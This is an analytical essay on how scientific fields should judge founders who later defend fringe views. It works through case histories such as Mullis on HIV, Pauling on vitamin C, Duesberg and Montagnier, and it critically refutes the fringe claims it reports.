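# How a field should weigh arguments from founders who later adopt fringe views

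## What is being judged when a founder turns to fringe views

Scientists who found or transform a field sometimes later defend claims that nearly all experts reject. When the scientist holds a Nobel Prize, this is informally called Nobel disease. *Nobelists Gone Wild*, a chapter of case histories by Lilienfeld, Basterfield and colleagues, cautions that nobody knows whether laureates are more prone to it than other scientists. Colleagues, editors and the public then have to work out how much of the earlier work still stands and how far to trust the person's other claims. In AI research, critics cite founders' later views against their early arguments about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some also dismiss AI risk (here, the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophe, including human extinction or loss of control) because of who believes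 in it.

The American biochemist Kary Mullis is a useful first case because his best work and his worst claim both concern HIV. Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a way of copying a chosen stretch of DNA. Two short synthetic strands attach to the DNA, one on each side of the double helix, and an enzyme extends each into a new strand. Heat then separates the strands, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle doubles the number of copies, so twenty cycles turn one molecule into about a million. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1993) gave Mullis half of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, its announcement mentioned that laboratories were already using PCR to detect HIV infections.

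Five years later, in an autobiography, Mullis denied that HIV causes AIDS. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, his reason was that the virus is barely detectable in people who have the disease. He predicted that later generations would find the HIV theory "as silly as we find those who excommunicated Galileo". Researchers had by then shown conclusively that HIV causes AIDS, and PCR can detect the virus's genetic material in blood before the body has made antibodies to it.

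Mullis's AIDS denial should not change how the field judges PCR. A laboratory can check PCR's results on samples whose status it already knows, and the inventor's opinion of AIDS does not affect the chemistry. Mullis was also not the main person improving the method. Higuchi recalls in *A Memoir of Inventing Real-Time PCR and Developing the ABI 7700* that Mullis conceived PCR in 1983 at the biotechnology company Cetus, and that by 1986 another group there had produced an enzyme that survives the heating step, so the reaction could run in a closed tube. According to National Geographic, after Mullis left the company, his contribution consisted mostly of popularising the technique and himself.

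Mullis believed in astrology and doubted that humans are warming the climate, but there is plenty of evidence to reject both views without considering his HIV denial. The denial matters more for claims that rest only on his word. A harmless example, from the Academy's announcement, is his account of getting the idea for PCR during a night drive in the Californian mountains, which no experiment can check. Kalichman (2015), in *Commentary on "Questioning the HIV–AIDS Hypothesis"*, reports a more serious concern about his word. He quotes the president of a European research society as saying that Mullis claimed to have altered data points to make results look more significant, to show how common the practice is. If that is right, it is a better reason than the HIV denial to want independent confirmation of any unpublished Mullis result, because it concerns his honesty with data rather than his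 judgement.

People also judge Mullis's standing, meaning the prize, the lecture invitations and the tone of the obituaries. The Los Angeles Times' *Kary Mullis, quirky Nobel laureate whose DNA discovery changed the science world* (2019) called him "widely respected and equally criticized". Standing depends on what an honour is for and on what follows from giving someone an audience. The Academy honoured an invention that still works. An invitation to teach medical students about HIV would have raised different concerns. A university could use PCR, ignore Mullis's views on AIDS, accept that he deserved the prize and decline to host his lecture without contradicting itself.

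People tend to answer these questions with a single judgment of the founder. In the magazine profile *Cresting controversy*, Ochert reports that some had concluded Mullis lost touch with reality after PCR secured his place in history. Even if they were right, the blood tests would still work.

### The terms

A *founder* is a person whose early work created a field or set its main questions. Alfred Russel Wallace, widely regarded as the founder of biogeography, is a clear example. Mullis, who invented a tool that many fields share, is a borderline case. A *fringe view* is a claim that nearly all relevant experts reject and that rests on weak or uncorroborated evidence, such as the claim that HIV is harmless. *Drift* is a founder's move from accepted work to years of sincerely defending a fringe view.

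An *argument* consists of reasons and evidence that others can inspect without trusting the speaker. The published recipe for PCR is an argument in this sense, since anybody with the reagents can try it. *Testimony* is a claim that people accept at least partly because of who makes it, like the story of the night drive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that when we believe a person, rather than our own eyes, "we rely on that person's authority". *Deference* means moving one's *credence*, the probability one gives to a claim, towards another person's because that person holds it. Someone who raises their credence in HIV denial from 1 to 5 per cent on hearing that Mullis, a Nobel chemist, believed it has deferred to him.

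An *ad hominem* is an objection that cites a fact about the person making a claim. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, someone rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because Thompson was once caught hunting without a licence. That objection is a fallacy, but some ad hominems are fair. Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* gives the case of a lawyer who challenges an eyewitness for having poor eyesight. This challenge is fair because the eyewitness is offering testimony, whereas Thompson's plan is something others can read for themselves. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* likewise says that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that whether an arguer is a liar has no bearing on whether the argument is valid.

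The *genetic fallacy* is judging a claim false only because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study showed that voters would insist on it. Concluding from this that the position is wrong would be the genetic fallacy. Klement notes that some logic textbooks also count calling a claim true because of its origin. *Guilt by association* is rejecting a claim because disreputable people or movements also hold it, as when opponents of smoking bans point out that the Nazis campaigned against tobacco.

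### When a view counts as fringe

Lilienfeld and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which laureates belonged in their survey, and adapted one from the science writer Michael Shermer. A "weird idea", in their sense, is

- logically impossible, or highly implausible in the light of scientific knowledge;
- roundly rejected by all or virtually all scientific experts; and
- dependent mostly or entirely on anecdotal or uncorroborated evidence.

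They call these criteria "admittedly fuzzy". They also require the person to have clung to the idea with considerable conviction for much of a career, because they don't consider merely entertaining an unsupported claim a lapse in critical thinking.

The extra condition matters a lot in Mullis's case. The Los Angeles Times obituary opens with a string of adjectives covering LSD, climate change denial, astrology and surfing. Only the climate denial and the astrology are claims about the world that experts could reject. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *The Man Who Photocopied DNA and Also Saw a Talking Fluorescent Raccoon* adds the raccoon encounter in its title, which Mullis said took place near his cabin. That is a report of one strange experience, not a thesis defended over a career. HIV denial, which Mullis put in a book and defended to journalists, fits the condition much better.

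The criteria don't specify when experts must have rejected an idea for it to count as weird. The survey's list of weird ideas includes Egas Moniz's promotion of lobotomy, the cutting of connections in the frontal lobes to treat mental illness. But Moniz won the 1949 Nobel Prize for lobotomy, so whatever one thinks of the operation now, it was hardly an idea that virtually all experts rejected at the time.

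Whether a scientist should be faulted for doubting that HIV causes AIDS depends on the evidence available at the time. Kalichman, a psychologist who has written a book on AIDS denialism, grants that there were many candidate explanations at the start of the epidemic, and that people raised legitimate questions about a previously unknown virus. Researchers established the cause within a few years. A scientist who doubted the role of HIV in the first years of the epidemic and then dropped the doubt therefore has nothing to answer for, unlike one who published the same doubt in 1998.

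Some minority views are eventually accepted. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, were out of favour for years before they became the basis of modern AI. AI risk was also a minority concern for years, and its standing has since changed. National Geographic reports that both *Nature* and *Science* turned down Mullis's paper on PCR, but rejection by two journals is far less than rejection by nearly every expert. Many ideas that experts did reject, such as astrology, are still wrong. Mullis's appeal to Galileo therefore doesn't help a listener judge whether his claim is true, because anyone with a rejected claim can make the same comparison.

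### Four common answers

Faced with a founder like Mullis, many people would say that we should judge only the argument. Klement argues that whether the cat is on the mat depends on the cat, not on who believes it or how they came to believe it. Likewise, an argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, whoever makes it. On this view, Mullis's claim about HIV fails because of the virology, and his astrology is irrelevant. This seems hard to fault as an account of what makes claims true, but it is less help to a patient deciding whether to take antiretroviral drugs, who can't check the virology and has to choose whom to believe.

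That patient is closer to the situation Kalichman has in mind when arguing that people should discount what scientists say according to their record. Kalichman was responding to a journal article that had presented Mullis and several other credentialed scientists as serious doubters of HIV. Kalichman distinguishes credentials, the degrees and appointments that institutions seldom take back, from credibility, which a scientist earns through "the sum of our accomplishments", including the embarrassing ones. A Nobel Prize therefore doesn't secure credibility for life. This seems right about how lists of eminent doubters influence the public, since such a list is an appeal to testimony and it is fair to examine the records of the people on it. But Kalichman's account of Mullis's record is rather indiscriminate. It lists LSD use alongside the alleged data-faking, though only the latter bears much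 on whether to believe a reported result.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues nearly the opposite in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019), which recommends keeping a thinker's rare successes and ignoring the misses. Alexander imagines a black box that prints scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half as good as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and Alexander guesses that it would remain so if only one hypothesis in a hundred were true, because testing ideas is much easier than having them. Even one in a thousand "seems pretty good". The essay compares original thinkers to this box. Newton produced theories of both gravity and Bible codes, and Alexander suggests that the same hypersensitivity to patterns lay behind both. The essay therefore favours what Alyssa Vance, in *Negative and Positive Selection*, calls positive selection, in which one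 great success is enough to rule a person in. But Alexander adds that ninety-nine stupid ideas should make anyone more suspicious of the hundredth, and that a beginner in a field should read a textbook.

Under the black-box argument, the box is worth using whenever *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the probability that an idea is true, *V* is the value of a true idea and *c* is the cost of a test. This inequality leaves out the harm false ideas do before anyone discards them. Alexander says the failures are easy to throw away, which was true of Bible codes but not of HIV denial. Kalichman attributes more than 330,000 deaths in South Africa, and the infection of 35,000 babies, to the denialist policies of President Thabo Mbeki, whose advisory panel included the molecular biologist Peter Duesberg. If false ideas do an average harm *h*, the condition becomes *pV* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, which fails even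 for a brilliant source if *h* is large enough.

A commenter on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* made a smaller-scale version of this complaint. The commenter used to make Alexander's argument, had sent people to an inventive but unreliable thinker because of it, and later regretted it. The commenter wrote that groups need a shared way of vetting people, and that a lone listener can't count on catching every manipulation. Alexander mostly agreed, saying he had been thinking more about books than about meetings in person.

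The remaining answer treats an idea's origins as evidence about it. Its defenders point out that everyone reasons this way when the origin is good. For example, a belief that comes from looking at a cat in daylight from six feet away is probably true, because looking is reliable. Klement accepts such inferences but finds that a belief's origin can rarely show that it is false. That would require an anti-reliable process, one that produces falsehoods much more often than truths, whereas wishful thinking and magic eight-balls are merely unreliable. So if a founder turns out to have reached a conclusion by an unreliable process, the founder's word no longer supports it, and its probability depends on the other evidence. On that evidence, HIV denial is almost certainly false anyway. When there is little other evidence for a claim, losing the founder's support can make it considerably less probable.

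### The order of the steps

Each of these answers fits part of the problem, and much of the confusion comes from applying one too early. The discussion below starts with what a field can look up and ends with the most contested decisions.

1. Date the record. Set down the founder's claims with the year of each and the state of the evidence in that year. For Mullis, the idea for PCR belongs to 1983 and the autobiography to 1998.
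2. Ask what caused the drift. A founder who wandered into an unfamiliar subject gives little reason to reopen the old work. If the cause was a habit that was there all along, such as brushing aside failed replications, the old work may need another look.
3. Separate argument from testimony. Whatever others have checked or reproduced no longer depends on the founder. (Philosophers say that a fully known argument "screens off" the identity of the person who made it.)
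4. Set the remaining deference. This applies only to claims that still rest on the founder's word, and it can differ by subject. Mullis on enzymes and Mullis on epidemics need not get the same credence.
5. Test objections from association. An objection that identifies a faulty process behind a claim may carry weight; one that only names the claim's other supporters usually doesn't.
6. Decide on honours and platforms. These decisions turn partly on consequences, such as who will act on what the founder says, and a committee that starts with them risks letting its opinion of the person settle its opinion of the work.

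## Documented cases and how to date them

A dated record is a short chronology of what a founder did and claimed. Ideally it is dull enough that the founder's admirers and critics could both sign it. It has seven entries:

1. the founding work
2. the first fringe claim
3. the distance between that claim and the founder's expertise
4. the evidence the founder offered for the claim
5. the test that refuted it
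6. the founder's response to the refutation
7. what became of the founding work

Each entry needs a year wherever one exists, and the second entry also needs a note of what other experts knew at the time. It also helps to check the original papers, because later accounts of a famous scientist's decline usually have a moral and can get details wrong in ways that support it.

### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

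Linus Pauling, an American chemist, began using quantum mechanics in the late 1920s to explain how atoms bond. He won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. He also won the Peace Prize for 1962 and is the only person to have won two unshared Nobels. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that when a graduate student asked Pauling how he had succeeded, he said he had lots of ideas and threw away the bad ones.

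Pauling's interest in vitamins is older than either prize. In 1941 doctors found that he had Bright's disease, a chronic inflammation of the kidneys. On his physician's advice he went on a low-protein, salt-free diet and took vitamin supplements. The disease came under control, and Pauling credited the supplements, although he had also changed his diet and could not tell which had helped. His public claims came decades later. In 1968 he argued in *Science* that very large doses of vitamin C help people with schizophrenia, and in 1970 he claimed that a gram a day cuts the incidence of colds by 45 per cent. He reportedly took at least twelve grams a day for much of his life, about two hundred times the recommended amount.

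Pauling's cancer claim came out of a collaboration with Ewan Cameron, a doctor at the Vale of Leven hospital in Scotland. Cameron and Pauling (1976), in *Supplemental Ascorbate in the Supportive Treatment of Cancer*, compared 100 terminal patients who had received vitamin C with 1,000 who had not. The usual dose was ten grams a day, by vein for about ten days and then by mouth. In the typescript of the paper, the treated patients survived an average of 204 days and the controls 50. Sixteen per cent of the treated patients lived more than a year, against 0.3 per cent of the controls. Cameron and Pauling concluded that the treatment was "of definite value", and surmised that starting it earlier might extend a life expectancy of five years to twenty.

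Nobody had assigned patients to the two groups at random. Half of the treated patients came from an earlier report by Cameron, and the controls came from the hospital's files for the previous ten years. Frances Meuli, a doctor, picked ten controls for each treated patient, matching them on type of cancer, sex and age. She sensibly did this without knowing how long the treated patients had lived.

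A more serious problem remained, which was the date from which survival was counted. A treated patient entered the study once at least two clinicians had agreed that conventional treatment could do no more. For a control, Meuli had to find an equivalent date in old notes, and sometimes that was the patient's final admission for terminal care, which may come very late in an illness. The two averages differed by 154 days. If doctors who had vitamin C to offer gave up on conventional treatment five months sooner than their predecessors, a sugar pill would have produced the same result.

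Lilienfeld and colleagues make a different criticism of the study, that the controls were not matched by age, stage of cancer or performance status (a rating of how well a patient manages daily life). They are contradicted on age by the typescript, which describes matching to within five years and marks the exceptions. It does not describe any matching on performance status, so that part of the criticism stands. The error about age makes Pauling look a little more careless than he was, and a dated record ought to correct it.

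The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota then ran a proper comparison, a double-blind trial in which neither the patients nor the doctors treating them knew who was getting the vitamin. *No vitamin-C benefit found in Ca trial* (1979) reports that 60 patients with untreatable tumours took ten grams of vitamin C a day and 63 took a placebo. The survival curves of the two groups completely overlapped, and the doctors found no difference in appetite, activity or pain. Two more Mayo trials, published in 1983 and 1985, also found no benefit.

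Pauling's reply to the Mayo trial was stronger than most accounts suggest. According to *Vitamin C Pills Put to the Test for Cancer*, he argued that nearly all the Mayo patients had previously received chemotherapy, which might have destroyed the immune response that vitamin C was supposed to strengthen. Only four of the 100 Scottish patients had received chemotherapy. The Mayo researchers were sceptical but aware of Pauling's "legendary reputation for being right about all sorts of things". His objection was specific enough to test, but it also narrowed his claim, because the 1976 paper had recommended vitamin C for advanced cancer without that restriction.

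*Does Vitamin C Help with Terminal Cancer?* points out that the trials of the 1980s gave vitamin C only by mouth, and that researchers did not realise until the 1990s how much difference it makes to give the same dose by vein. So the Mayo trials did not test exactly what Cameron had done. This is a fair reason to study the intravenous treatment separately, but it does not support the fourfold survival figure, which was never based on a sound comparison.

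Pauling dismissed the negative trials and kept promoting high doses of vitamin C. He seems to have been sincere. When he developed prostate and rectal cancer in 1991, three years before his death, he had two operations, declined the other standard treatments and relied on vitamin C.

In 1976, Pauling had a badly supported hypothesis that nobody had properly tested. His confidence was already excessive, but "fringe" fits the claim much better after the third Mayo trial than before the first. The vitamin trials gave other chemists no reason to revisit his account of chemical bonds, which they had been using for decades.

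### Peter Duesberg and HIV

Pauling had moved from chemistry into medicine. Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, stayed much closer to his original field. He wanted to know which part of the Rous sarcoma virus causes cancer in chickens. In 1970 he and Peter Vogt showed that the virus could no longer turn normal cells cancerous when it lacked a particular piece of its genetic material. That piece was a gene called *src*, the first known oncogene, or cancer-causing gene. Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus then discovered that healthy cells carry a version of it, for which they shared a Nobel Prize in 1989. This history is from the New York Times obituary of Duesberg, reposted by adamfoxie (2026) in *Pioneered Work on AIDS, Shock His Peers*.

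Duesberg's fringe claim dates to March 1987, when *Cancer Research* published his *Retroviruses as carcinogens and pathogens*. Most of the abstract is about cancer. Duesberg argued that retroviruses, the family that includes the Rous virus and HIV, are common in healthy animals and people and usually lie dormant, and that an infected cell has about a one in a hundred billion chance of turning cancerous. He then extended the argument to AIDS. Smith (2024), in *HIV Denial in the COVID Era*, quotes his conclusion that the virus was "not sufficient to cause AIDS" and that there was no evidence it was necessary. A virologist could have accepted everything he wrote about leukaemia and still asked why HIV had to behave like other retroviruses.

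Duesberg knew retroviruses as well as almost anyone, and had joined the US National Academy of Sciences the year before, but Kalichman points out that he never did any research on HIV itself. A record that mentions only his expertise or only his lack of HIV research will mislead. Smith thinks Duesberg's standing did a lot of harm because it gave the claim instant credibility with people outside the field.

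David Sanders, a virologist who had been a graduate student in Duesberg's department, recalled that in the early days Duesberg "correctly pointed out" that scientists did not fully understand how HIV caused disease. By 1987, however, most researchers already agreed that it did. Scientists can know that something is lethal before they know how it kills. When the journalist Jon Cohen spent three months investigating the dispute for *Science* in 1994, he found that most AIDS researchers complained that Duesberg was using uncertainty about the mechanism to dismiss a large body of other evidence.

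Duesberg attributed AIDS to a mixture of recreational drugs, malnutrition, poverty and AZT, an early AIDS treatment. Testing this against the HIV theory would need a large group of people, some infected and some not, in which how people lived had no bearing on whether they were infected. Haemophiliacs, whose blood does not clot properly, came close to meeting this condition because some of the blood products that British hospitals gave them between 1979 and 1986 carried HIV.

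Darby, Ewart and colleagues (1995), in *Mortality before and after HIV infection in the complete UK population*, followed all 6,278 males on the national haemophilia register, of whom 1,227 had been infected with HIV. Among those with severe haemophilia, the death rate was steady at 8 per 1,000 a year before 1985. Over the next eight years it stayed at 8 in patients without HIV, but in patients with HIV it rose to 81 by 1991–92. At the uninfected patients' rates, the infected group would have had about 60 deaths over the period, but it had 403.

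Followers of Duesberg could answer that haemophiliacs were dying of their disease and its treatment, a claim described in the Independent's *HIV link to Aids proved in last blow to sceptics*. This was a reasonable worry, because the more blood products patients received, the more likely they were to be infected. About 42 per cent of the severe cases had HIV, against about 5 per cent of the milder ones. But if the treatment were causing the extra deaths among infected patients, the rate of extra deaths should have been lower in the milder cases, who received much less of it. Instead, the rates were almost the same, at roughly 41 extra deaths per 1,000 a year in severe haemophilia and 42 in the milder form.

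The same figures count against AZT as the cause. Haemophiliacs with HIV did not take it widely until about 1989, but their extra deaths had already reached 19 per 1,000 a year in 1985–86 and 34 in 1987–88. There is also no obvious reason why patients who happened to receive a contaminated batch would have used more recreational drugs than the others.

Duesberg did not change his mind. He had joined a group calling for a reappraisal of the HIV theory in 1991, and in 1996 he published a popular book, *Inventing the AIDS Virus*. He influenced Christine Maggiore, an American with HIV who had volunteered as an HIV educator until she met him in 1994. She came to believe that her test had been a false positive, took no antiviral drugs while pregnant or breastfeeding, and campaigned for other women to do the same. Her daughter died of AIDS-related pneumonia in 2005, aged three, and Maggiore died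 in 2008.

President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa said in 1999 that AZT was toxic and that his government would not provide it. In May 2000 he invited Duesberg and other denialists to debate the cause of AIDS with HIV scientists. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV was the cause, but the government later restricted nevirapine, a donated drug that reduces transmission from mother to baby, and obstructed international grants.

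The figure of over 330,000 deaths that Kalichman cites comes from Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. Their method is simple. For each year from 2000 to 2005 they calculated

lives lost = AIDS deaths × (share of patients the country could have treated − share it did treat).

In 2004, for instance, about 320,000 people died of AIDS. The researchers judged that the country could have treated 40 per cent of those in need, but it treated about 10 per cent, so they counted 96,000 lives lost. Their total for the six years was 334,300 lives.

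The number depends heavily on how much coverage one thinks was feasible. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that coverage could have reached 50 per cent by 2005, when neighbouring Botswana had reached 85 per cent. Assuming 40 per cent instead lowers the total to 226,800, and assuming 70 per cent raises it to 503,300. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* cites a separate estimate by Nicoli Nattrass, who compared the country with the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. Nattrass estimated 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The two estimates cover different periods, so it is partly luck that they are close, but a figure in the hundreds of thousands seems reliable.

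It is much harder to say how many of these deaths to attribute to Duesberg. Chigwedere and colleagues blame the government's decisions. Critics call Duesberg's advice instrumental, and Smith lists both him and Maggiore as influences on Mbeki. Yet Mbeki had rejected AZT before the panel met, and he had other denialist advisers. It is fair to say that Duesberg lent his scientific standing to a policy that caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, but his personal share of them can't be determined from the record.

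Duesberg also turned against his own discovery, insisting that oncogenes do not cause cancer and heckling colleagues who thought they did. He argued instead that damage to whole chromosomes causes cancer. This view was better received than his view of AIDS. In 2007 *Scientific American* published his article on it and conceded in an editorial that there was "at least a chance" he was significantly right about cancer, though surely wrong about HIV.

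Cancer biologists continued to accept the 1970 result after Duesberg changed his mind. The review *Cancer Genes* treats *src* as the first proof that genes can cause cancer, and *Stem Cell Theory of Cancer* credits Duesberg and Vogt by name. The finding did not depend on Duesberg's authority, because by then other laboratories had sequenced the gene, found it in normal cells and identified the protein it makes.

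### Luc Montagnier and diluted DNA

In 1983, a French team led by Luc Montagnier announced the discovery of HIV, the virus that Duesberg called harmless. Montagnier and his colleague Françoise Barré-Sinoussi shared half of the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for it. In 2009, Montagnier published a paper claiming that DNA from disease-causing bacteria and viruses gives off electromagnetic waves, even after extreme dilution in water.

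In a 2010 interview, Montagnier defended the "high dilutions" used in homeopathy, which treats illness with substances diluted until little or nothing remains. He said that at a dilution of 10⁻¹⁸, a calculation shows that "there is not a single molecule of DNA left". His arithmetic was right, since a tube that began with a trillion copies of a DNA molecule would contain, on average, a millionth of one copy. He said that his team still detected a signal, and concluded that water has a memory. Most scientists would suspect the instrument, the surroundings or a contaminated tube long before they drew that conclusion.

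The paper appeared in a journal that Montagnier had founded and edited, which accepted it two days after he submitted it. The claim could still be true, but publication added almost no support beyond his own word, because he edited the journal and outside experts could hardly have examined such a radical claim properly in two days. A reader who treated "Nobel laureate" and "published paper" as two separate reasons for belief would have been relying on Montagnier's authority both times.

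Although he was still studying microbes and their DNA, his claim was about physics, which was further from his expertise. He came to argue that waves from microbial DNA underlie most neurological diseases, including Alzheimer's, and that DNA can "teleport" from one test tube to another. He also maintained that vaccines cause autism. Unlike the teleportation claim, this one had been tested in controlled studies, which did not support it.

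Montagnier's fringe views extended even to AIDS, for which he promoted untested natural remedies in a denialist film in 2011. It is therefore risky to assume that a founder stays reliable within the founding subject. Montagnier's word on how to treat AIDS deserved less weight in 2011 than in 1983. POZ's *RIP French Virologist Luc Montagnier* reports that by the time he died, he had lost much of his standing among scientists and had spoken out against COVID-19 vaccines, but that the consensus still regarded his HIV research as groundbreaking.

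### William Shockley and Ronald Fisher

William Shockley moved furthest from his original field. As a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, he developed the transistor with John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, and the three shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics. He later became a professor at Stanford, where he turned to genetics. By the early 1970s he was arguing that the gap in average IQ scores between Black and white Americans was largely or entirely genetic.

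Lilienfeld and colleagues quote Shockley telling a television audience that his research led him "inescapably" to this opinion. They date the broadcast to 1974, but the source they cite for it is from 1973, so at least one of the years is wrong. The error hardly matters here, since they also quote a similar printed statement from 1972. It would matter if a decisive study had come out in between.

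Shockley's inference was flawed, though no single experiment refuted him in the way that the Mayo trials refuted Pauling. Black and white Americans also lived in very different conditions, so one would expect a gap in average scores whether the environment explained all of it or none of it. Because the gap fits both explanations equally well, it cannot lead anyone inescapably to one of them.

Shockley also based a policy proposal on the claim about IQ. He argued that average intelligence would fall because Black people were having children faster than white people, and he endorsed paying people he considered genetically disadvantaged to undergo sterilisation. The record should list this proposal separately from the claim, because some objections to it are moral and would stand whatever geneticists found. Engineers can test whether a transistor amplifies a signal without settling either dispute.

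The distance between the scientist's field and his later claims is easy to record for Shockley, but not for Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics. Fisher disputed that smoking causes lung cancer, using the tools of his own field. He was an expert on drawing inferences from data but not on lung disease, so whether he had strayed from his field depends on whether one counts the method or the subject. His case also shows that a lack of relevant technical skills can't explain all these errors.

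Other people can at least check a statistical objection of this kind. The general doubt behind it, that two things may go together without one causing the other, is reasonable, and it applied just as much to HIV and deaths among haemophiliacs. Darby and colleagues addressed it by comparing patients who had received different amounts of treatment and showing that infection had the same effect regardless of the amount. Someone who raises such a doubt should be able to name a result that would settle it, and should accept that result if it arrives.

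### Records without a clean break

It is tempting to read all these lives as good science followed by bad. For some founders the dates do not allow it.

Brian Josephson won a share of the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physics for predicting, as a Cambridge research student, how an electric current can pass through a barrier that should stop it according to classical physics. By the late 1960s he was a follower of Maharishi Mahesh Yogi, the founder of transcendental meditation. His project on the links between quantum mechanics and consciousness dates from the early 1970s, and in 2001 he wrote that quantum theory might one day explain telepathy. His interest in these ideas began before he won the prize, so the prize did not cause it. Because meditating is not a fringe view, his adoption of one should be dated from the statement about telepathy, about thirty years after the meditation.

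Josephson also defended cold fusion, the discredited idea that nuclear reactions can happen at room temperature. Many laboratories had failed to reproduce the original result, and he replied that "phenomena in materials are sometimes difficult to reproduce". That is true, and he knew a good deal about materials, but the same reply could be given after any number of failures, so it isn't a reason to believe this result.

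Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, was a committed spiritualist while he was doing excellent biology. He believed the Davenport Brothers, a pair of American stage magicians, had supernatural powers, and that Frederick Hudson, a known fraud, had photographed the spirit of Wallace's dead mother. He also believed in phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, and fiercely opposed vaccination. No cutoff year would separate his biology from his spiritualism, so readers have to judge his work claim by claim.

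The biologist Lynn Margulis raises a different difficulty, because she had once been right against the consensus. A record that begins with her first fringe claim would omit this and make it look as if she was always wrong when she disagreed with other experts. The record should include both earlier successes and earlier failures, because readers can infer little about a person's judgement from one success unless they know how many times that person challenged the consensus.

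### What the cases can support

The four fullest records can be set side by side.

| | Pauling | Duesberg | Montagnier | Shockley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding work** | Chemical bonds, from the late 1920s | First cancer gene, 1970 | Discovery of HIV, 1983 | Transistor (Nobel Prize 1956) |
| **Fringe claim** | Vitamin C prolongs life in advanced cancer, 1976 | HIV does not cause AIDS, 1987 | Diluted DNA emits signals, 2009 | Racial IQ gap is mostly genetic, by 1972 |
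| **Distance** | Chemistry to medicine | Same family of viruses, but no HIV research | Same microbes, but a claim about physics | Physics to human genetics |
| **Evidence offered** | 100 patients compared with 1,000 old files | Behaviour of other retroviruses | His team's own measurements | Differences in average scores |
| **Evidence against** | Three Mayo Clinic trials | Death rates among haemophiliacs | No DNA left to emit anything | Environment could explain the same gap |
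| **Response** | Blamed earlier chemotherapy | Never retracted | Insisted the dilutions were right | Called his conclusion inescapable |
| **Founding work now** | Kept | Kept, although he disowned it | Kept | Kept |

*The Nobel Prize-winning scientists who ruined their legacies by staying alive* (Williamson, 2026) expresses a common view of such careers in its title. These scientists did ruin their reputations, but the bottom row of the table suggests that they did not ruin their work, which other scientists had taken over and could defend without them.

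These four cases are weaker evidence than they look. People remember the four as founders because their early work held up, and a scientist whose early work collapsed along with their reputation would probably not appear in a list like this. Celebrated work does sometimes fail, as with lobotomy, for which Egas Moniz won his prize. The cases show that founding work can hold up after its founder adopts fringe views if it has good evidence of its own, but not that it usually does, so a field still has to check the evidence.

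The documented cases are poor evidence of how common drift is. Lilienfeld and colleagues describe seven laureates in detail and list fourteen more, but they chose them for having held odd beliefs and offer them only as proof that brilliant people can go badly wrong. Some entries also don't meet their own requirement of a long-held conviction. For J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, they mention only an interest in psychic phenomena and 34 years' membership of a society for studying them. To estimate a rate, someone would have to take every laureate from a given period, find comparable scientists who did not win, and search equally hard for odd beliefs in both groups. The search would be the difficult part, because reporters ask laureates about all sorts of subjects and rarely ask other scientists.

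## Why distinguished scientists drift

No study has shown that Nobel laureates hold fringe views more often than other scientists. *Scientific elite revisited* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2020) counts 590 winners of the science prizes between 1900 and 2016, so the 21 laureates in the survey by Lilienfeld and colleagues are about 3.6 per cent of the total. This figure is rough, and nobody has produced a comparable one for scientists without a prize.

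So there may be no special "disease" to explain. But individual founders still went wrong for some reason, and that reason affects how much of their early work a field should re-examine.

### Fame and luck

A scientist's fringe views are more likely to become public if the scientist is famous. Suppose that 5 per cent of laureates and 5 per cent of other scientists hold a fringe view, and that the press finds out about 60 per cent of those laureates but only 2 per cent of those other scientists. The public would then know of fringe views in 3 per cent of laureates and 0.1 per cent of other scientists, and would conclude that laureates were thirty times as prone to them. These numbers are made up, but the effect must exist to some extent.

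Luck also makes a founder's later work look worse than it is. A great discovery takes ability and usually luck, such as working on a question when it happened to be answerable. Ability carries over to the next project but luck generally doesn't, so a less extreme result tends to follow an extreme one, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. In the simplest model, if a scientist's best-known result is *x* standard deviations above the field's average, and the correlation in quality between two results by the same person is *r*, the next result is expected to be *rx* standard deviations above average. With *x* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, that is 1.5 standard deviations, which is still better than nine results in ten but looks like a decline. Prize committees choose people for their most extreme result, so they select for luck as well as ability.

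Laureates' careers fit this picture fairly well. Li and colleagues examined the papers that laureates wrote before their prizes, excluding the prize-winning work. The best of these papers were equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, as in ordinary careers. Good papers also clustered in "hot streaks". Ordinary scientists usually have one streak, lasting about 3.7 years, whereas laureates averaged nearly two, each typically lasting about five years. Since 88 per cent of the prize-winning work came during a hot streak, anyone who remembers a laureate for that work is comparing the rest of the career with its best few years.

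Regression to the mean can explain why a scientist's later work is ordinary, but not why it is absurd. A virologist whose luck has returned to normal should write ordinary virology papers, not deny that HIV causes AIDS. Lilienfeld and colleagues mention regression in connection with Donald Glaser, a physicist who won a Nobel Prize for inventing the bubble chamber. He never had comparable success after moving into psychology, but his work there was not fringe.

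### Distance from the founder's own field

Lilienfeld and colleagues' main explanation is that critical thinking is surprisingly specific to a subject. In one classic type of experiment, people learn to solve a puzzle about destroying a stomach tumour with rays without damaging the surrounding tissue. They often do no better afterwards on a puzzle with the same logic but a different setting. Experts also seem to rely more on intuition when they leave their own subject. Lilienfeld and colleagues compare them to Michael Jordan, whose gifts as a basketball player did not make him a good hitter in baseball.

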